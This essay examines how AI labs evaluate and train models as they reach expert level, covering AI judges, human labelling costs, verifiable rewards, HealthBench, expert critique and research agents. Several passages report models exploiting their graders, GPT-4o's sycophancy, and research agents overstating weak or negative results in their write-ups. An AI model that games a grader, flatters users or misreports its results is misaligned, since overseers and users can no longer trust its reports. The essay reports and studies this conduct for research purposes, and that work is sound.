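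As models pull ahead of professionals, comparing them with professionals becomes less useful for telling which model is best. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports results on GDPval-AA, a GDPval variant that rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748, Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. On the usual scale, Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 implies it would win about 81% of their comparisons. These ratings don't measure how often an expert would choose a model's work over a colleague's. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, have no GDPval row.

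OpenAI still uses GDPval in its research. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published by OpenAI, links larger gains on the test to faster growth in businesses' use of the company's strongest models. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence that GDPval measures what customers value.

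### Self-preference and shared errors

OpenAI's grader agreed with experts less often when judging capable OpenAI models, which belong to its own family. Experts also agree less with one another about strong models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's, but on other companies' models the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this pattern with earlier evidence that models favor their own answers. The overall agreement rate of 65.7% therefore hides differences between models, though lower agreement doesn't prove that the extra mistakes favored OpenAI.

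A lab could use a judge from another company, or a panel of several judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority verdict is right only 80% of the time, and their agreement makes the wrong verdicts look certain.

Banerjee and colleagues provide a small test of whether AI judges agree more with each other than with people. On helpfulness, judges from two developers agreed with each other 84% of the time, while one of them agreed with two human annotators 72% and 76% of the time. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.44 between the two judges and 0.43 and 0.50 between that judge and the annotators, so the judge was no closer to the other judge than to the people.

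He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had models label what tutors were doing in lesson transcripts. In preliminary work, they found that agreement depended more on the underlying model than on the kind of expert they told it to imitate. Asking one model to play five different pharmacists would therefore provide much less than five opinions. They instead combined labels from several companies' models. Even with instructions that two experts had refined over six months, the combined labels matched the experts' on only 57.8% of the test items. Not all of the remaining 42% is shared error, because a panel choosing among so many labels can be wrong without all its members making the same mistake.

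An experiment on user corrections by Don-Yehiya and colleagues gives more direct evidence of shared blind spots. Gemini 3 Flash was worse at picking out a corrected answer when it couldn't have fixed the error unaided. A judge about as capable as the model under test will tend to miss the errors that the model can't detect either, which are the ones a lab most needs to know about.

### What to hand over and what to keep

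An AI judge can do most of the grading. It can check answers against a key written by experts, and it can compare successive versions of one model during training, since the judge's bias probably changes little from one version to the next. If the score suddenly jumps, people should read some of the answers, in case the model has learned to get higher scores without giving better answers.

People need to label a random sample of answers from each new model, because the correction for one model may be wrong for the next. Suppose the judge overstates the old model's pass rate by six points but the new model's by only one. If the new model's true pass rate is 80%, the judge reports 81%. A lab that subtracts six points gets 75%, about the same as for the old model, and misses the improvement.

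A judge can also become unreliable when the models it tests change. Developers often train a small model to judge, which can work better than prompting a frontier model. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, argue that the standard evaluation of these judges leaves out practical questions, including whether the judges will still work on answers from future models.

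The number of human labels a lab needs depends on how precise its estimate must be. Without an AI judge, a lab needs about 1,850 expert labels to estimate a pass rate of about 74% to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. With a judge no better than the model being tested, it needs at least 925. At GDPval's $86 per review, the judge saves at most $80,000 of the $160,000 cost. For a margin of five points either way, the lab needs 300 labels without a judge, or at least 150 with one. A lab that wants separate figures for children and for elderly patients needs that many labels for each group.

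The sample used to validate a judge has to be random, because experts can't measure how often the judge is right overall by labeling only the answers on which judges disagree. Those answers are better for improving the judge. In the study by He and colleagues, experts labeled such cases and explained their reasons, and a model used the explanations to rewrite an early draft of the instructions. This took a few extra hours of expert work. The panel reached 64.9% accuracy with the rewritten draft, compared with 57.8% using instructions that experts had spent six months refining. Two methods that revised the instructions without expert labels made them worse than the original draft. A lab that has used labels to improve a judge can't fairly use them again to validate it.

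An average score also doesn't measure how serious the failures are. When other experts reviewed the GDPval tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a professional, they rated the work catastrophic about 3% of the time, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis. If 1% of a model's answers are that bad, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none. A judge can help by flagging suspicious answers for experts to read, but the experts also have to read some of the answers it passed.

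The experts have to be available when the next model arrives. *EuroExec* (2026), an expert-graded test of business decisions, notes that extending such a test to newer models gets harder as the organization loses access to the original graders. New experts may be stricter or more lenient, but if they also regrade some of the old answers, the lab can tell a change in the graders from a change in the models.

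## What can experts add once models match them?

A model that answers as well as the pharmacists who grade it may have little left to learn from them. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton, both leading researchers in reinforcement learning, go further and argue that relying on experts holds a model back. They make two separate claims about human data.

A model that learns by imitating human writing can't find a theorem there that nobody has proved. Silver and Sutton also think that labs have already used, or soon will use, most of the writing that could still improve a strong model.

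When an expert scores a treatment that nobody has tried, the score reflects the expert's judgment of what will happen. Suppose a new dosing schedule would cure 80% of patients and the usual one cures 60%, but pharmacists choose the usual one because the new one looks reckless. A reward model trained on their choices will steer the language model away from the better schedule, and hiring more pharmacists won't help.

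### Learning from results

Silver and Sutton would instead reward a model for the measured results of its actions, such as exam scores for a tutoring system or a user's sleep and resting heart rate for a health assistant. Their main example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

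Verifiable rewards have also greatly improved language models in mathematics, logic puzzles and programming, as Ye and Benton (2026) note in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. In one common method, the model writes 16 answers to a problem and a program checks them. If 4 pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing answer is 0.75 above average and each failing one 0.25 below. Training then makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. Nobody has to know how to solve the problem, as long as the program can check the answers.

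Models now produce mathematics that no expert could have demonstrated to them. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. The Xena Project reported the next month, in "...and the proof is checked in Lean", that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Readers of those proofs don't have to rely on a mathematician's opinion that every step is correct.

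No program can check a treatment plan the way a proof checker checks a proof. If one treatment plan cures 80% of patients and another cures 82%, a trial needs about 6,000 patients on each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A model learning by trial and error would also have to try bad plans on real people. A pharmacist can predict how well a plan will work in ten minutes without testing it on anyone, though the prediction may be wrong.

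Which result the lab rewards also matters. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes profit, sales and likes. Thumbs-up ratings, which are close to likes, helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that combines several measurements and adjusts when users say they are dissatisfied. Such a reward might not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy early, because users' first reactions favored the worse model.

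Their proposal keeps a small role for people, whose feedback would guide a much larger amount of automatic learning. But that feedback would come from users, who don't need expertise to report, for example, whether a headache went away.

Silver and Sutton also expect agents to keep learning over years of work, but the evidence for that was less encouraging in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the results suggested that models struggle to learn from experience. This casts doubt on the prediction about lifelong learning, but not on training with automatic checks, which already works.

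### Who writes the tasks and the checks?

Problems for this kind of training don't stay useful for long. If all 16 answers pass or all 16 fail, no answer is better than the average, and the model learns nothing. A lab therefore needs a steady supply of problems that its newest model can solve only some of the time.

The vendor Scale responded to Silver and Sutton by saying that the new era will require new infrastructure. Scale would profit from building it, but the claim is plausible, since the workplace simulations that labs already use take a lot of work to create.

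The checks contain mistakes too, and these matter more as models improve. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that about 6% of the labels in one part of ImageNet, a famous collection of images, are wrong or ambiguous. Suppose 6% of the answers in a training key are also wrong. When a model is right 70% of the time, about 12% of its answers marked wrong are actually correct. When it is right 98% of the time, that share rises to about 75%, and the lab needs someone who can tell whether the model or the key is wrong.

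Models increasingly do this work. Clark says that most people he meets at leading labs and around Silicon Valley now write code entirely through AI, and increasingly have it write the tests and check the code too. At Anthropic, models also draft training tasks.

A model that writes both a program and its test can make the same mistake in both. If it reads "within 30 days" as excluding the thirtieth day, the program and the test will both exclude that day, so the program will pass. A different model might catch the error, and so might a person who knows what the customer meant.

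A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. If the code accidentally counts 1 as a prime number, for example, a flawless proof may answer a different question. A mathematician can often read the definitions and the final statement far more quickly than a long proof, so the checker still saves a great deal of expert time.

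### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests models on health questions, where no program can check most answers. Physicians wrote the rubrics for its 5,000 conversations. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

An AI judge applies the rubrics, and an answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 7 for asking about other medicines and 3 for plain language, and subtracts 8 for suggesting a dangerous dose. An answer that recommends an ambulance in plain language but also suggests the dangerous dose earns 5 of 20 points, or 25%.

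OpenAI also tested whether physicians could improve on its models. Some physicians wrote answers without AI, and they scored well below the models. Others tried to improve answers written by the company's models of September 2024 or April 2025. Those who started with the older answers improved them on average, but those who started with the newer ones, from about seven months later, did not.

The unaided physicians' scores probably exaggerate the gap. Doctors rarely write long chat replies, and a detailed rubric rewards answers that cover everything. A doctor who writes only "call an ambulance now" may give the best advice and still miss half the points.

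The result for the newer models is harder to dismiss, because those physicians could keep the whole answer and change only what they thought was wrong. However, the rubrics record other physicians' opinions, so an editor who disagreed with them would lose points even if the editor was right. Such opinions can differ widely, as they did among the three psychiatrists who rated mental health answers. The experiment is good evidence that physicians no longer improved typical answers by the rubrics' standard, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have written that standard without physicians.

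The main danger comes from a model's worst answers, not its typical ones. The survey reports that the best models roughly doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but that their worst-case scores were about a third lower than their average (about 40% for a model that averages 60%). The models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. A physician who adds nothing to an average answer could still prevent harm by catching a bad one, but only if something brings it to their attention.

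HealthBench also leaves out much of what a clinician does. *MoveBench* (2026), a test of sports and health coaching, points out that existing medical tests mostly measure whether a model can provide information or reason about diagnoses. They don't test whether it can guide one person through a changing plan. Someone who coaches a patient for three months finds out which advice the patient ignored, but a rubric for a single conversation doesn't cover this.

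### Critique instead of writing

Experts who can no longer write better answers than a model may still be able to say what is wrong with its answers. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to look for bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Annotators inserted bugs into code and described them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should find. People who used CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and they reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

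At that time, a person and a model together seemed to review best. Models have since taken over more of the reviewing, as Clark's account of engineers suggests, and researchers have looked for ways to get more out of a few hours with an expert.

Ling and colleagues at Microsoft asked finance professionals to criticize business reports instead of writing them. Each person saw three model-written answers side by side, chose the best, and explained what they liked and what would improve it. The researchers designed the questions to take less than five minutes per query. A model then revised the answers, using either the written critiques or only the votes.

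Another 100 professionals compared the results without knowing which was which, and rated both kinds of revision higher than the answers the first group had liked best. The written critiques led to more improvements that drew on knowledge of finance, while the votes were better at identifying irrelevant material to cut. Most of the improvement came from answers that had initially been weak. Both methods used the experts' choices, so the comparison doesn't show how much a model could have improved the reports without expert input.

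### Training on a few expert comments

Ye and Benton studied a harder problem, in which a lab wants to train a model on expert judgment but an expert can read only a small fraction of the model's outputs. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B to write short stories, and they trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the first experiment for a research proposal on AI alignment.

In their method, a smaller grader scores the outputs during training. After a while the model learns to exploit the grader's weaknesses. The researchers then collect new comments from the expert, use them to correct the grader and continue training.

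They measured each method's success as a percentage of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores for up to roughly 100,000 outputs. That training raised the stories' scores by 39 points out of 100 and the research plans' by 18, which the table shows as 100%.

| How the smaller grader learned | Stories by Qwen3-8B | Research plans by Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| It received no expert guidance | 8% | 39% |
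| It received a rubric based on the expert's comments | Up to 35%, with a 50th of the expert's work | About 35%, with a 30th |
| It trained on the expert's comments | About 80% with a 20th, or 100% with a third | 100%, with a tenth |

For the stronger model, Haiku, grading with the rubric was no better than grading without it. But training the grader on the expert's comments still added the remaining 61% of the possible improvement. Ye and Benton suggest that more intelligent models may benefit less from explicit grading guidance. Their results support this for instructions in a prompt, but not for expert feedback in general.

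The comments also mattered more than the scores. A grader that learned only from the expert's scores stopped being useful within 200 training steps of each update, because the model found ways to exploit it. A grader that learned only from the written comments did as well as one that learned from both.

The "expert" in all of these experiments was a larger Claude model. The researchers chose this setup to imitate people supervising a model, but it is also an example of a model replacing the expert. It also makes the feedback unusually consistent. When Claude Opus 4.1 scored the same story repeatedly, its scores typically varied by only four or five points. Scores from a group of human experts would vary not only from this kind of noise but also because the experts hold different professional views.

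Even a tenth of the work can be expensive. If 100,000 judgments become 10,000, and each takes a pharmacist ten minutes at $100 an hour, the cost falls from about $1.7 million to about $170,000. A lab could afford that for an important skill, but not for every skill it wants to train.

### Asking experts about the disputed cases

He and colleagues used experts more sparingly still. In their tutoring study, they measured how much six models disagreed about how to label each remark:

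$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

Here n is the number of models and p_c is the share of them that chose label c. D is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if each chooses a different label. If three choose one label, two choose a second and one chooses a third, D is 0.56. The experts then helped with labels at several levels of disagreement, and a model rewrote the labeling instructions.

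The researchers tried three ways of involving the same two experts. The table shows how often the models' combined labels matched the experts' own afterwards. A range means the researchers tested several versions.

| Who revised the instructions | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (first draft) | – | 53.4% |
| A model alone | None | 53.1% |
| A model, with experts approving or editing its changes | 0.9 hours | 52.0% to 53.7% |
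| A model, after experts answered its questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| A model, after experts labeled 60 cases each and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| The experts, over six months | About 300 hours | 57.8% |

Asking the experts to approve the model's changes achieved almost nothing. This should worry a lab that has models draft its tasks and gives a pharmacist five minutes to approve each one. The pharmacist might add more by working through a few difficult cases without first seeing the model's version, and explaining the decisions.

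The same experts did both the 300 hours and the three hours, so the figures don't show that three hours can replace 300. They had already spent six months with the transcripts when the three-hour sessions began, and newcomers might have given much less useful reasons. This was also a single project with only two experts.

The study also doesn't show that choosing disputed cases caused the improvement, because the researchers didn't compare them with cases chosen at random. Ye and Benton did try choosing the outputs on which the expert and the smaller grader disagreed most, and it worked no better than choosing at random. How researchers ask may therefore matter more than which cases they choose.

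### Agents that do research

Once a model can do the work and much of the checking, experts might still be needed to decide what is worth doing. Research is a good test of this idea because part of the job is choosing a question and recognizing when an answer is good enough.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, further credits for computing, and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

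The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to the original authors' ideas. But both papers were clearly rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as important findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and neither spent half of its model budget.

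The agents also had AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended accepting a paper. The agents needed to change the experiments, but they mostly responded by adding caveats to the text. In this case, knowing what to do about the faults was a bigger problem than finding them.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same problems, which makes it less likely that a single model or a badly designed agent caused them.

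Epoch AI ran an experiment that depended less on reviewers' taste. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew about the human method.

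Choosing the question is harder to test. The agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) chose their own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as good enough, or nearly good enough, for a workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low scores for novelty. Nobody compared these ratings with human decisions. Changing the one or two sentences that described the research area changed the kind of research the agents did, so the person who wrote them still had a large influence.

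OpenAI's mathematics release mostly avoided this difficulty because the model didn't have to decide which theorems were worth proving. The company gave it about 4,000 problems, usually with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI". The results are still strong evidence against the idea that original work always needs an expert's guidance, because finding a proof can take great originality even when someone else has chosen the problem.

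The labs report that models already contribute to in-house research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this does not appear in the 81-page system card. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction.

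That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a decision. Suppose a researcher chooses the question, the dataset and when to stop, and Claude makes 97 smaller choices about which experiment to run next. The researcher makes 3% of the decisions but may determine most of the outcome.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives a different impression of users outside this research setting. In about 400,000 coding sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, at least with the models of that period.

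### The bottleneck at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about people working with many agents comes from Anthropic's study of its own staff. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026 agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. They conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for the agents' output. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

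Managing agents has become a larger part of employees' work, rising from 10% to 22% of their sessions. Many of them could not read everything their agents write. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) cites the study's estimate that an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a week. A 40-hour week spent only reading would cover about 9% of it.

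These figures show that Anthropic still uses people's judgment, but not that the judgment is irreplaceable. An agent may be waiting because the employee has information it lacks, because a company rule requires approval, or because the employee is away. The waiting time looks the same in all three cases. Hochstein adds that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

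Anthropic could learn more by recording what happened after an agent waited for an employee. If employees approved the agent's plan 98% of the time, and the other 2% rarely mattered, most of the waiting would be unnecessary. If they changed the plan in one case out of five and the changes usually improved the result, they would be contributing a great deal. An even better test would be to let agents continue without an answer on some low-risk tasks and compare the results.

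When hiring, Anthropic's managers now put more emphasis on judgment and the ability to work independently, and less on technical expertise, which hints at the skills the company expects to need. Clark said that Anthropic was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. This is one company's opinion about whom to hire, and its managers could be wrong about which human skills will last. It also counts against hiring specialists for their technical knowledge, which is a common reason to hire them.

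### Five roles for an expert

Automation has gone much further in some parts of an expert's work than in others. The last column of the table is a judgment based on the studies in this section and the earlier evidence about AI feedback and AI judges.

| Role | What models can do now | What an expert can still add |
|---|---|---|
| Writing answers | Match or beat experts on many self-contained tasks | Examples of work that models do badly, and knowledge that isn't in their training data |
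| Comparing outputs | Make most routine comparisons | A random sample of judgments to measure the model's errors, and comments on its reasons |
| Writing rubrics | Draft criteria, revise them and apply them to thousands of answers | A decision about what counts as good, with reasons drawn from difficult cases |
| Finding failures | Find many bugs and many weaknesses in research papers | Faults that the models share or that nobody has thought to test for |
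| Setting aims | Propose questions and make many smaller decisions | A sense of which questions matter and when to abandon an approach |

The evidence that models match experts is strongest for writing answers. HealthBench compared the two directly in medicine and GDPval did so across 44 occupations, and models have improved since. The evidence is next strongest for comparing outputs, although experts are still needed to measure a model judge's mistakes when there is no answer key.

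Writing rubrics and finding failures are only partly automated, and the division of work between models and experts is changing. Models can easily produce a long list of criteria or possible faults. An expert contributes most by saying which items on the list are wrong, which are missing and why. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a move in this direction at Anthropic, where a team that used to write short texts for the company's website handed that work to AI and began writing prompts and tests for Claude.

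Setting aims is the least automated, but the evidence for this is also the thinnest. It comes largely from two rejected papers, five papers that only AI reviewers assessed, and a company's description of its own work. Better models could change this as quickly as they did for the physicians. A more capable model could take over all of setting aims except the part that depends on people's right to decide rather than their skill.

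Automating the easier roles may also make experts worse at the harder ones. He and colleagues point out that experts who spend hours with the data instead of months have less time to learn from it. Hochstein makes a similar point about companies that stop hiring the junior engineers who would later become senior ones. A pharmacist learns to recognize a dangerous answer partly by checking thousands of ordinary prescriptions. If models do all of that checking, labs will need another way to train experts for the difficult cases.
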